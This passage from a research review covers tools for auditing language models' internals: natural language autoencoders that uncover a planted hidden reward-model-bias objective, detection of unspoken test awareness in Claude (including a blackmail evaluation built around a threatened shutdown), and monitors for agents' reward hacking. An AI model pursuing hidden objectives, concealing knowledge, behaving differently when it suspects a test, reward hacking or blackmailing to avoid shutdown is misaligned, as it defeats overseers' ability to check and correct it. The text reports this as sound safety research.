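The figures in the first row come from Anthropic. In a typical successful audit without training data, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found explanations describing this as an example of "known reward model biases". In a separate check on nine prompts, some explanations named the Oxford study.

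The NLA mainly helped auditors connect an odd behaviour to its cause, which the SAE's features had failed to do. It did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

A success rate of 12–15% is still low. At 13% per run, ten independent runs would include at least one success about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but someone would have to recognise a correct report among the ten.

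Auditors with only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the invented documents almost immediately. The NLA was, if anything, a distraction. Auditors with all the training data did worse because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and mostly searched there. Searching documents therefore works well if the relevant documents exist and the auditor looks in the right place. Anthropic notes that in practice such data may be extremely rare, or no specific data may be responsible.

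### The layer that named the cause

The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. The researchers chose that layer because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there, so they already had some idea where to look. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but did not mention reward models.

When the same researchers evaluated NLAs on three ordinary Claude models, they also placed the NLAs two-thirds of the way through each model. An auditor who followed that practice here could have read many accurate statements about the model's habits but missed the reason for those habits.

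One possible explanation is that the model represents its reason while deciding what to do, and later layers need only the decision. Similarly, the chess transformer may no longer have needed the reasons behind its estimate of a move. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier work with SAE features had not found reward-model bias in later layers either, so the omission is less likely to be specific to their NLAs.

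An auditor who doesn't know which layer to read could try reading many at once. Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA for Qwen3-8B the activations from 28 layers. This made it better at naming six secret words and more sensitive to concepts the researchers injected at an early layer. A standard NLA had recovered the secret words more reliably from early layers than from the layer it was trained on. But training still rewarded the 28-layer NLA only for reconstructing layer 24, so it may leave out information from other layers that doesn't help with that. Their tests did not include a hidden objective like this one.

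### What the NLA already knew

The comparison between the NLA and the SAE was uneven. Both learned from generic text, but only the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned about the biases from the invented documents.

The NLA may therefore have decoded "reward model biases" from the activation, or it may have decoded only chocolate and an omelette and added the rest from what it had learned about the Oxford study. In the second case, the audit would be closer to questioning the model indirectly than to reading its internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out the model's latent knowledge.

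The results from different layers are some evidence for the first explanation. The NLAs at the later layer often mentioned the biases, so if they also started as copies of the audited model, they should have been able to supply the cause from memory too.

Starting from a copy is an advantage for a company that audits its own model. But researchers would need to start the NLA from a version of Haiku that had never encountered the documents to find out how much it reads from an activation alone. Tests on other models suggest that such an NLA could recover some secrets. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs trained on ordinary models to copies that had each learned to conceal a word. The right word appeared in the explanations at 12–25% of the prompt positions tested, and a word concealed by a different copy appeared at no more than 2.8%.

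More extensive retraining can make an existing NLA useless. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B still worked on lightly retrained copies, but not on a coding version trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens. They also tried NLAs on three copies trained to give harmful advice, such as risky financial tips. Reports based on the NLA output scored 2.67 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.80 for an auditor that could only question the models and 3.55 for the best method. The NLA output usually began with the genre and format of the text and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing, so the auditor often missed its importance.

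### Planted secrets and real ones

The success rates also depend on how researchers plant a secret. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, the training method greatly affected how easily tools such as activation oracles and the Jacobian lens revealed a quirk. Quirks blended into a model's normal training were often harder to find than those added afterwards.

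The Haiku model and its Llama copy differ in a similar way. Sheshadri and colleagues report that when researchers asked the Haiku model to complete a third-person description of "the assistant", its responses revealed information about reward-model biases in 11.4% of samples. The same method almost never worked on the finished Llama copy. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help equally with ones that arise naturally.

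### A gap in vocabulary

The SAE missed the model's hidden objective because the SAE's training text did not contain it. The concept itself was not alien, since "it does what it thinks reward models like" is easy to understand, and the SAE would probably have missed an equally rare fact about gardening. The failure still looks like the kind described in the argument about misunderstanding, because the tool had access to the model's activations and its labels for individual habits were accurate, yet it missed the fact that mattered most for safety.

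The NLA's success supports part of the reply, because a more expressive tool recovered the concept without producing especially long output. It does not show that the tool would work on a concept people lack, because the researchers had described this concept in English before the model learned it. The model therefore learned the concept and the words for it together.

Šekrst and Geld observe that an NLA replaces the SAE's learned dictionary with ordinary English, which is far more flexible. But if a model had a concept that no short phrase described well, an NLA might do what the SAE did here and accurately describe several of the model's habits without identifying what connects them.

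## What long explanations cost: looking for test awareness

An NLA can describe a concept only at the tokens where someone runs it. Its explanations are long, so researchers usually run it on a small sample of tokens and may overlook what the model represents elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had this problem when they looked for test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. A model has test awareness if it represents its situation as a test, whether or not its output mentions this.

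"This is a test" is an ordinary thought, so we can learn little from the study about alien representations. But the third premise of the argument about misunderstanding is that people sometimes skip a representation because reading it takes too much effort, and that can happen with ordinary content too.

### Suspicions that do not appear in the text

Safety tests are most informative when a model behaves as it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down and that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers see whether Claude blackmails him. If it refrains only because it suspects a test, the result is a poor guide to what it would do to a real engineer. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and expressed no suspicion in its reasoning, but an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario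 designed to manipulate me".

To measure how often this happened, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript, leaving out its calls to software tools, and generated one explanation for each. An AI grader read the explanations. If it found test awareness in at least one, the researchers counted the whole transcript as showing it.

The grader had to distinguish a reference to a test from a description of the task. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness and "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and the grader's labels matched theirs 97% of the time. The distinction is still subtle, because a model might recognise the style of a GPQA question without concluding that it is being tested.

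### Results from 16 evaluations

The researchers applied this method to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. The method found test awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the 16, and on seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never stated a suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files.

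The figures were much lower in real use. The researchers found signs of awareness in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai and in 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both of those transcripts were about designing evaluations, so the grader probably mistook an accurate description of the topic for a suspicion of being tested. The researchers used this 4% as a rough estimate of the false alarm rate, but with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. A result just above 5% is therefore weak evidence of awareness, while 26% is much harder to dismiss as false alarms.

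Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so the researchers tried to change that belief and checked whether the measurements changed with it.

First, the researchers steered the model with a direction derived from prompts that told the model it was being tested. On all six evaluations, steering towards the direction raised the measured awareness and steering away lowered it. This shows that the NLA can detect the direction. It is weaker evidence about ordinary transcripts, because the researchers had added the direction to the same activations that the NLA then read.

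They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a GPQA question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured test awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Some of the fall may have come from removing the exam format, which the explanations often described.

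Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure is useful for comparing evaluations but not for estimating how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. A score of 20% does not mean that the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time.

### What the sample missed

The blackmail test was the only evaluation on which Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts. It should have been an easy case for the NLA, but the NLA indicated awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's own text did.

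The researchers attribute this mainly to sampling. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and the suspicion took up only a small part of each. Suppose a response has 4,000 tokens and the relevant passage has 20. Each random token has a 0.5% chance of landing in the passage, so the chance that at least one of 50 does is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

A larger sample would help, but it would take people longer to read. The table assumes 500 tokens per explanation, 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

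| Tokens explained | Chance of touching the passage | Words to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 22% | 18,750 | 1.3 hours |
| Every 20th token (200) | 100% | 75,000 | 5.2 hours |
| 560 at random | 95% | 210,000 | 14.6 hours |
| All 4,000 | 100% | 1,500,000 | 104 hours |

Even spacing is much more efficient than random choice here, but only because the example fixes the length of the passage in advance.

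Sampling only partly explains why the suspicion was missed. The researchers also found that explanations of tokens right next to the stated suspicion did not mention awareness. If only half the explanations inside the 20-token passage mentioned it, the chance of detecting it with 50 random tokens would fall from 22% to about 12%. An NLA that needed less compute would let researchers read more tokens, but it would not fix explanations that leave the suspicion out.

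Larger samples also produce more false alarms, because a single flagged explanation is enough to count a transcript as aware. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of ordinary transcripts with 50 explanations each and 43% of those with 560. Requiring two or more flagged explanations would reduce the false alarms but would make a brief suspicion easier to miss.

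### Millions of words for one transcript

Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript at about 500 tokens per explanation produces 5 million tokens, or roughly 3.75 million words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take about 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider about 10,000 tokens the practical limit for running an NLA on every token, and real audits often involve longer transcripts. The NLAs they released for open models produce shorter explanations, averaging about 130 tokens, but reading all of them for the same transcript would still take about 68 hours.

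The explanations are also awkward to read. Their writing quality declined steadily during training, which rewarded accurate reconstruction rather than good prose. One passage about the rabbit couplet had the heading "Fragmentary amateur content with varied topics". Using a logarithm of the reconstruction error in the reward may have caused part of the decline. In informal experiments without the logarithm, the explanations were better written and more coherent at the same FVE, but training took longer and one measure of their usefulness fell slightly.

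Summaries save time but lose information. FVE dropped when explanations were shortened, and the drop may have grown during training. Rewriting the explanations to be coherent also lost information, partly because it removed claims that contradicted one another. Some of those claims were probably false, so removing them could help a reader, but a contradiction can also be informative. If four passages describe a business email and the fifth describes a staged scenario, a summariser might drop the fifth because it doesn't fit.

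Training an NLA is also expensive. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that is about $1,700, which many research groups could afford. The researchers warn that the cost may be prohibitive for the largest models.

### Attribution graphs take longer still

Other interpretability tools can require more human time for each token. An attribution graph shows which features led a model to predict a particular next token and how those features influenced one another. In 2025, Anthropic reported that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the graphs for prompts of only tens of words. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports that a graph for one short factual prompt in a small model routinely contains 600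 to 5,000 features.

Much of the work is sorting these features into groups with a common meaning. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) puts the time for a complete graph at one to two researcher-hours, while reading one NLA explanation takes about a minute and a half at the speed assumed above. The graph shows how one feature leads to another, which an NLA explanation doesn't, but making one by hand for each of the 4,000 tokens in a long response would be impractical.

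AI can now do the sorting cheaply. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini describe and group the features, which cost 3 to 6 cents for a heavily simplified graph and about 61 cents for a denser one. They tested it on 100 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, completing "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires working out that the state is Texas. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant features but GPT-5 mini missed them.

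Birardi and Paulo used fixed rules to group features by how they responded to a few related prompts. To check the groups, they suppressed the features for one state, amplified those for Texas, and counted how often the model changed its answer to Austin. It did so for 40 of 49 states with their groups and 38 of 49 with groups made by people. However, similar swaps between paintings, where the model had to give the painter's first name, succeeded only 18.9% of the time. The forum post *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, which describes an earlier version of the method, expresses low confidence that it would generalise to long chains of thought without changes.

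### What AI readers get wrong

The test-awareness study would have been impractical without an AI reader, because one person would need about 65 hours to read 50 explanations for each of 50 transcripts. AI agents can also investigate an attribution graph instead of just labelling it. In *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, agents answer plain-English questions about a model by following links through the graph. On three tasks, including finding a word that a model had learned to conceal, they did about as well as methods designed for the task, or better.

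But an AI reader can miss information that the explanations contain. In *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs*, Bowkis and Africa (2026) studied small models that monitored AI agents for reward hacking, which means getting a good score without really doing the task. They ran an NLA on each monitor's activations at eight evenly spaced points and gave the explanations to a second model to read. A reader with half a billion parameters did little better than guessing. On one dataset, larger readers, up to 7 billion parameters, got more information from the same explanations, so some of the failure was due to the reader and not the NLA.

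AI labels can also be correct but too general. On arithmetic problems, Patel and colleagues found that their labels were too coarse to show the method the model was known to use. Similarly, in the character counter, accurate labels for separate features did not show the curve that connected them.

Filtering adds a different kind of error. Patel and colleagues generated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and looked at only ten themselves. They thought two were interesting. In one, the model had to continue "the highway begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active before it predicted "Fork", apparently because it was going to name a river. This is an efficient way to find good examples, but it doesn't show how many interesting graphs the filter rejected. Those could easily include an unfamiliar representation, since an AI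 judge might mistake it for noise.

Two AI readers may also make the same mistake. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about a later Claude model. That model's evaluators came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to parts of the test-awareness study. The NLA was a modified copy of Claude, and Claude both rewrote the prompts and judged whether the new versions were more realistic. The hand-graded explanations are a useful check on the grader, but they cannot show whether an explanation was true of the activation.

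Automated readers may also respond to wording more than meaning. In one of Denamganaï's tests, a reader used the NLA's own reconstructor to choose the account of a conversation that best matched an explanation. For Qwen, the reader scored about 18% of the way from guessing to perfect. When the true account was paraphrased, it no longer did significantly better than guessing.

### Running a cheap probe first

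A probe could check every token, and the NLA could explain only those with high scores. A probe on an activation of 5,000 numbers takes about 10,000 arithmetic operations, while a model with 27 billion parameters needs roughly 7 trillion to write a 130-token explanation. If a probe gave false alarms on 1% of a 10,000-token transcript, a person would have to read about 100 unnecessary explanations. At 500 tokens each, that would take 2.6 hours, compared with 260 hours to read an explanation of every token.

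Bowkis and Africa found that probes were the best method overall for recovering what the monitors had noticed but not reported. They did better than NLA explanations and, on most datasets, better than the monitors' chains of thought. But a probe gives only a score, and researchers have to train a separate one for each model and type of task.

This arrangement would make sense for test awareness, because researchers know what they are looking for and can collect examples. It would be less useful for an unfamiliar concept. If the probe gives a low score at the relevant token, the NLA never runs there and cannot correct the probe's mistake. Auditors could reduce this risk by also running the NLA on some randomly chosen tokens, but they would then face the same sampling problem as before.

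### Choosing which tokens to explain

Choosing better tokens doesn't necessarily require a probe. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, researchers generated 4.7 million explanations, one for every token in their transcripts, and had an AI judge decide which were relevant to a known threat. They then looked for ways to predict which tokens would have relevant explanations.

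The best simple method chose tokens using only the structure of the chat, meaning who wrote a token, which part of the conversation it was in and how far along it came. It usually did better than methods based on the model's activations, attention or uncertainty. An audit counted as successful if it produced at least one relevant explanation. With only 5% of the tokens, the structural method kept 99.5% of a full reading's success rate for instructions hidden in a document and 95.8% for concealed words, compared with 76.1% and 59.4% for random choice. On a dataset of lies, where the evidence was spread throughout the conversation, the structural method kept only 81.3%.

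These figures would probably be worse in a long audit. The typical transcript had between 74 and 264 tokens, depending on the dataset, so a 5% sample was about 4 to 13 tokens. When the researchers required three relevant explanations instead of one, the figure for concealed words fell to 56.8%. A single AI judge decided which explanations were relevant, and a relevant explanation could still be false.

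The method also learned from labelled explanations of the same threat, so it selects places where that threat has appeared before, and an unfamiliar threat might appear elsewhere. In the blackmail test, the suspicion was confined to a short passage inside a long response. An auditor could use the chat structure to decide to read the response, and perhaps to favour its beginning or end, but not to pick out those tokens.

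Another option is to ask a question so that the answer provides an informative token. Bowkis and Africa asked their monitors whether an agent had engaged in reward hacking, then ran the NLA on the activation at the yes-or-no answer. On two of three datasets, this revealed more than running it on eight evenly spaced tokens, and on the third it was about as good. At ordinary positions, the explanations mostly described the format of the text. For one task, they described technical command-line text both for an agent that cheated and for one that solved the problem honestly.

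But asking a model about test awareness could create the suspicion that the question was meant to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model asked whether a transcript comes from an evaluation can connect clues it had not connected before. It may also answer dishonestly. Reading the activation at the answer might help with dishonesty, but not with suspicion created by the question.

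### Evidence from human readers

Most of these tests measured how well AI systems read the output. Denamganaï writes that the value of an NLA for oversight depends on whether a human monitor can tell a true account from a false one, but used automated readers in the experiments. The contest to find a hidden objective involved people, but the teams differed in both tools and access to training data, so the contest could not isolate the effect of longer or less readable output.

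In their part of a 2025 review of research on attribution graphs, Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey listed a related measurement as an open problem. They wanted to know how long researchers take to find and confirm the right explanation after noticing a new behaviour, and which tools shorten that time.

A controlled study could give people the same transcripts and randomly assign them to read full NLA explanations, AI summaries of those explanations or the transcript alone. If people with the full explanations missed a suspicion that the text clearly mentioned, that would be a reading error rather than a fault in the tool. The study would need about 80 people in each group to distinguish reliably between success rates of 60% and 80%. If each person judged only one transcript and took 78 minutes to read 50 explanations, the group with the full explanations would still spend just over 100 hours reading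 in total.

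## The proposal to study representations that have no human counterpart

Pierucci and colleagues propose a research programme, xeno-interpretability, to look for representations that researchers can find in a model but nobody can explain. They call these xeno-representations, from the Greek word for a stranger. Test awareness presents the opposite problem, because it can be hard to find in a model's activations but is easy to describe once found.

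### Finding a representation and saying what it means

The proposal starts from three sets. M contains every distinction that a particular model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, such as refusal and sentiment. The remainder is X:

X = M \ H

An unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas doesn't belong in X. Nobody has met a mermaid, but people understand the word because they know about women and fish.

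The boundary between H and X depends on what counts as adequate, and Pierucci and colleagues give no precise test for adequacy. In the example of a model with its own category for a polite lie, the phrase "polite deceit in a hurry" captured 77% of the category. A lenient reader would put that category in H, while a strict one would put it in X. The boundary also moves as people learn. Some of AlphaZero's chess concepts arguably crossed it when grandmasters began to use them.

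The paper distinguishes designating a representation from interpreting it. Designating a representation means saying which one it is, for example by giving its coordinates or a procedure for detecting it. Interpreting it means saying in human terms what distinction it encodes. In 1967, astronomers found a radio source that pulsed every 1.3 seconds. They could designate it, by pointing a telescope at it and timing it precisely, before anyone knew it was a spinning neutron star. Researchers can both designate and interpret the direction for refusal, but they could only designate a xeno-representation.

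### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues use a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor to argue that there are more possible distinctions inside a model than there are descriptions.

1. A description is a finite string of symbols, which may be words, mathematics or computer code.
2. All possible descriptions fit in one endless list, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. Mathematicians call such a collection countable.
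3. A property of a model's internal state corresponds to a set of states, namely those that have the property.
4. If there are infinitely many states, no list can contain every set of states.
5. Some properties therefore have no description.

The surprising fourth step is that, given any supposedly complete list of properties, we can construct one it leaves out. We pair each property on the list with a different state, then define a new property that applies to each of these states exactly when the property paired with it does not. The new property differs from every property on the list for at least one state, so it cannot be on the list.

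The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that indescribable properties are possible. The same argument applies to a thermostat, because room temperature varies continuously and so has infinitely many possible values. Almost all sets of temperatures have no description, but the thermostat uses only one set, such as everything below 19 degrees. The argument also applies to a river or a pendulum, so it doesn't show anything specific to language models.

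Pierucci and colleagues concede that most sets of states are arbitrary and should not count as representations, and that whether trained models use any that fall outside human concepts is "an empirical question". They also accept that real networks store numbers with limited precision and so have finitely many states. A system with N states has 2ᴺ properties, and a person could in principle describe each one by listing the states that have it. Three on-off switches have 8 states and 256 properties, and the lists would fit on a few pages. An activation of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ states, so most such lists would be impossibly long. For real networks, the argument is therefore about how long the descriptions are, since every property has one in principle.

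Another problem is that the first step allows descriptions in code. A model's parameters and the program that runs them make up a finite file that specifies every distinction the model draws, so a real model can't use any of the properties that the argument proves indescribable. For a model with 27 billion 16-bit parameters, the file takes up about 54 gigabytes. Nobody could understand the model by reading it, but we can't determine what people can understand by counting strings of symbols.

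### Searches that start from human concepts

The paper's point about research methods is stronger. Pierucci and colleagues ask why researchers keep finding familiar things such as refusal and sentiment in neural networks, which could organise information in an enormous number of ways. The question is similar to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about where all the extraterrestrials were.

They answer that most methods look for familiar things. Network Dissection, for example, compares the units of an image-recognition network with a fixed list of visual concepts. Persona vectors start from a plain-language description of a character trait. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers usually judge its results by whether they can label them coherently afterwards. Friedman and Duede (2026) similarly observe in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers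 studying whether language models have anything like beliefs or intentions typically match a model's internal states to categories from everyday psychology.

A successful probe for a human concept is not a good reason to infer that a model has no xeno-representations, meaning representations with no human counterpart. Suppose a probe for refusal would succeed 95% of the time whether or not the model had xeno-representations. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model had them should still think so after the probe succeeds.

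The criticism applies less to methods that start without labels, and those methods leave some things unexplained. Cammarata could not yet account for 2–4% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, and some of the word lists from J-space made no sense. These leftovers might include xeno-representations, noise, or ordinary content that nobody has recognised. The bias in the methods explains why researchers might have missed xeno-representations, but it is not evidence that they exist.

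### The imagined examples

Pierucci and colleagues say their examples are hypothetical. An "echoid" makes it more likely that words far apart in a text share a letter. They acknowledge that people could describe this completely, so by their definition it seems to belong in H. A "syntactic braid" tracks a joint relation between clause depth, position, punctuation and length. Grammar has no term for this relation, but researchers could probably write a formula for it. A "latent attractor" draws the activations from apparently unrelated inputs towards the same region, and no known property explains which inputs it affects. This best fits the definition of a representation with no human counterpart, although someone might still discover such a property.

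They also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what mathematical systems can prove about themselves. A model's activations for the two always have a midpoint, because they are lists of numbers that can be averaged. They point out that the midpoint matters only if the model does something systematic with it. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that models generally do. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names, its activations settled on one country or the other by the middle layers.

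Smell is a more realistic example. The paper describes the Principal Odor Map, a learned space in which molecules that smell alike lie close together. The map also helps predict how distantly related animal species respond to smells. English has no word for most positions on the map. Like the chess concepts, these positions are hard to describe but could be taught by example, in this case by having people smell the molecules found there.

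### What adversarial inputs show

The best evidence that models use patterns people don't notice comes from adversarial inputs. These are ordinary inputs with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a model give the wrong answer. For example, a model might classify an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, even though it still looks like a dog to a person.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that models make these errors because they respond to real patterns in the data. Many researchers had treated the errors as flaws in the models. Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation in four steps.

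1. They took ordinary labelled photographs and chose a new label for each, such as "cat" for a dog.
2. They changed each photograph very slightly, so that an existing classifier gave it the new label.
3. They trained another classifier on the changed photographs and their new labels. To a person, the labels looked wrong.
4. They tested this classifier on unchanged photographs with correct labels.

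The model classified normal photographs with good accuracy, although people could see nothing in its training photographs that matched the labels. The small changes made to the training photographs labelled "cat" must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in normal photographs of cats. The researchers call these patterns non-robust features, because they help with prediction but a small change can reverse them.

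A simplified example shows how a pattern can be both reliable and invisible. A photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny images, consists of 3,072 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by +1 or −1 according to a fixed pattern and averages the results, and that this average is typically 0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs. Each number varies by about 0.25 from one photograph to the next, so the difference is far too small to see in any one place. But if the numbers vary independently, the average varies by only 0.25/√3,072 ≈ 0.0045, so it separates cats from dogs almost perfectly.

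Changing every number in a photograph of a dog by 8/255 ≈ 0.031 in the direction of its sign raises the average from −0.02 to about 0.011, which changes the classifier's answer to "cat".

Nobody could see this pattern, but a short formula describes it completely. Similarly, people can't see the ultraviolet markings that bees see on flowers, but they understand what the markings are. Adversarial inputs are therefore good evidence that models perceive things differently from people, but much weaker evidence that models have concepts people could not grasp. People may also partly perceive such patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed the labels that machines would give adversarial images, and did better than chance on most of them.

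Some adversarial inputs may not involve a meaningful pattern. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of an image classifier from different random starting points. If a changed image also affected the copies, they inferred that it exploited a pattern in the data. Otherwise they called it an adversarial bug, a blind spot of one model. On CIFAR-10, bugs made up a sizeable share of the successful attacks when the changes were very small, while larger changes mostly exploited patterns in the data. The researchers also made images to fool one model but not its copies. Ordinary flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts restored the right answer for about 86% of these, compared with under 5% of standard adversarial images.

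Superposition offers a third explanation: an attacker can activate an unusual combination of features whose small overlaps add up to a wrong answer. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks where they knew what each feature meant. The attacks closely matched those they had calculated from the overlaps. As two networks' arrangements of features became more similar, the share of attacks that worked on both rose from 5% to 98%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also found evidence for this cause in toy models and in ResNet18, an image-recognition network. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, ordinary features were enough to produce adversarial inputs. But they describe superposition as sufficient, not necessary, so their result doesn't rule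 out the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found.

Language models can also respond to text that looks meaningless. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for strings that two small models could translate back into given English sentences. A sentence about a rising share price became a jumble of code symbols, German fragments and a few recognisable words. The researchers gave such strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked them questions about the content.

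| Form of the text | Correct answers about invented facts | Correct answers to simple mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Normal English | 98% | 88% |
| Strings found by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |

The strings worked much better than shuffled words, even though the five models had played no part in the search. But every string stood for an ordinary English sentence, so this is another case of familiar content in an unfamiliar form. The models seemed to filter out the irrelevant symbols and infer the meaning from the rest.

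Models that combine images and language still have this weakness. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik (2026) found that attacks on images could reduce such models' performance to almost nothing, and that randomly transforming the images raised it to about the level of models trained to resist attacks. Under Crawford and colleagues' classification, the attacks' sensitivity to these transformations might suggest that many of them exploited blind spots rather than patterns in the data, but this is only a guess because the two studies used different models and transformations.

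### Why human text may keep concepts familiar

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers then train them on human instructions and preferences. Human categories are among the most useful regularities in this material, so a model that predicts it well should learn many of them. Pierucci and colleagues agree and expect a large overlap between model and human concepts, but they argue that training rewards whatever helps with the task, including intermediate steps that no person has named.

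They think cooperation between AI agents could weaken the influence of human language. They cite an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents first learned to communicate in human language and then trained on a task that rewarded them only for succeeding. Their messages remained useful to one another but drifted from normal language. In other experiments, agents invented codes that worked almost perfectly but that people could barely interpret. These results show that training can produce unfamiliar codes, but not that the codes carried unfamiliar content, since a code for a familiar concept like "red square" can be just as hard to read.

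### Whether capable models converge

Another reason to expect familiar concepts is that different models may come to represent the world in much the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of its arguments is that the more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer representations can support them all. It also cites research that finds similarities between neural networks and brains. If capable models and brains are approaching the same representations, few of a model's representations should lack a human counterpart.

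To compare two models, the researchers list the *k* items that each model represents as most similar to a given item, calculate the share of items that appear in both lists, and average this share over all the given items. Among 78 vision models, those that performed best on a range of tasks also resembled one another most. Language models became more similar to vision models as they got better at predicting text, even when the language models had learned only from text and the vision models only from images.

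Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures used to support such claims exaggerate how similar large models are. Wider models have more numbers in each activation, which raises some similarity scores even when the representations are unrelated. Deeper models have more layers, and researchers often report only the best match between a layer in one model and a layer in the other. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 such pairs, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600, so the deeper models' best match is more likely to score well by chance.

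Their correction shuffles the items in one model so that, say, the picture of a harbour goes with the caption for a cathedral. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They repeat this many times, find the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, and calculate

corrected score = (observed score − chance threshold) / (1 − chance threshold)

with a minimum of 0. If the observed score is 0.45 and the threshold is 0.40, the corrected score is 0.05/0.60 ≈ 0.08.

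The correction greatly weakened the evidence that the overall arrangement of representations converges. For one common measure of that arrangement, the correlation between similarity and a language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart the items are. They regard this as refining the original hypothesis, not refuting it.

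The agreement may extend beyond close neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) linked all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then compared which links the models had in common. More capable models shared more links, even after the correction. But when the researchers also required the links' lengths to match closely, the trend flattened. So the latest evidence supports convergence on which things are related, both locally and overall, but much less on exact distances.

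### Why agreement between models is not enough

None of this would prove that people can understand what the models share. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could learn the same distinction even if people have no concept for it. For example, two wine experts might agree on which wines taste alike while a beginner couldn't tell what they were basing their judgment on.

An adversarial input made for one model often works on another model trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this happens because both models learned the same non-robust features. If they are right, models sometimes converge on patterns that people can't see.

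The similarity measures are also unlikely to reveal a rare representation. A xeno-representation active for only one picture in 1,000 could completely change that picture's neighbours and still lower the average overlap by no more than about 0.1 percentage points, assuming it had little effect on the neighbours of other pictures. A test on Wikipedia images and captions would probably miss the representation anyway if it concerned something like oversight or software tools.

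*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a paper by philosophers, raises the more basic objection that Huh and colleagues never clearly say what models are supposed to converge on. They refer to a probability distribution over events in the world, but a distribution is not itself a representation.

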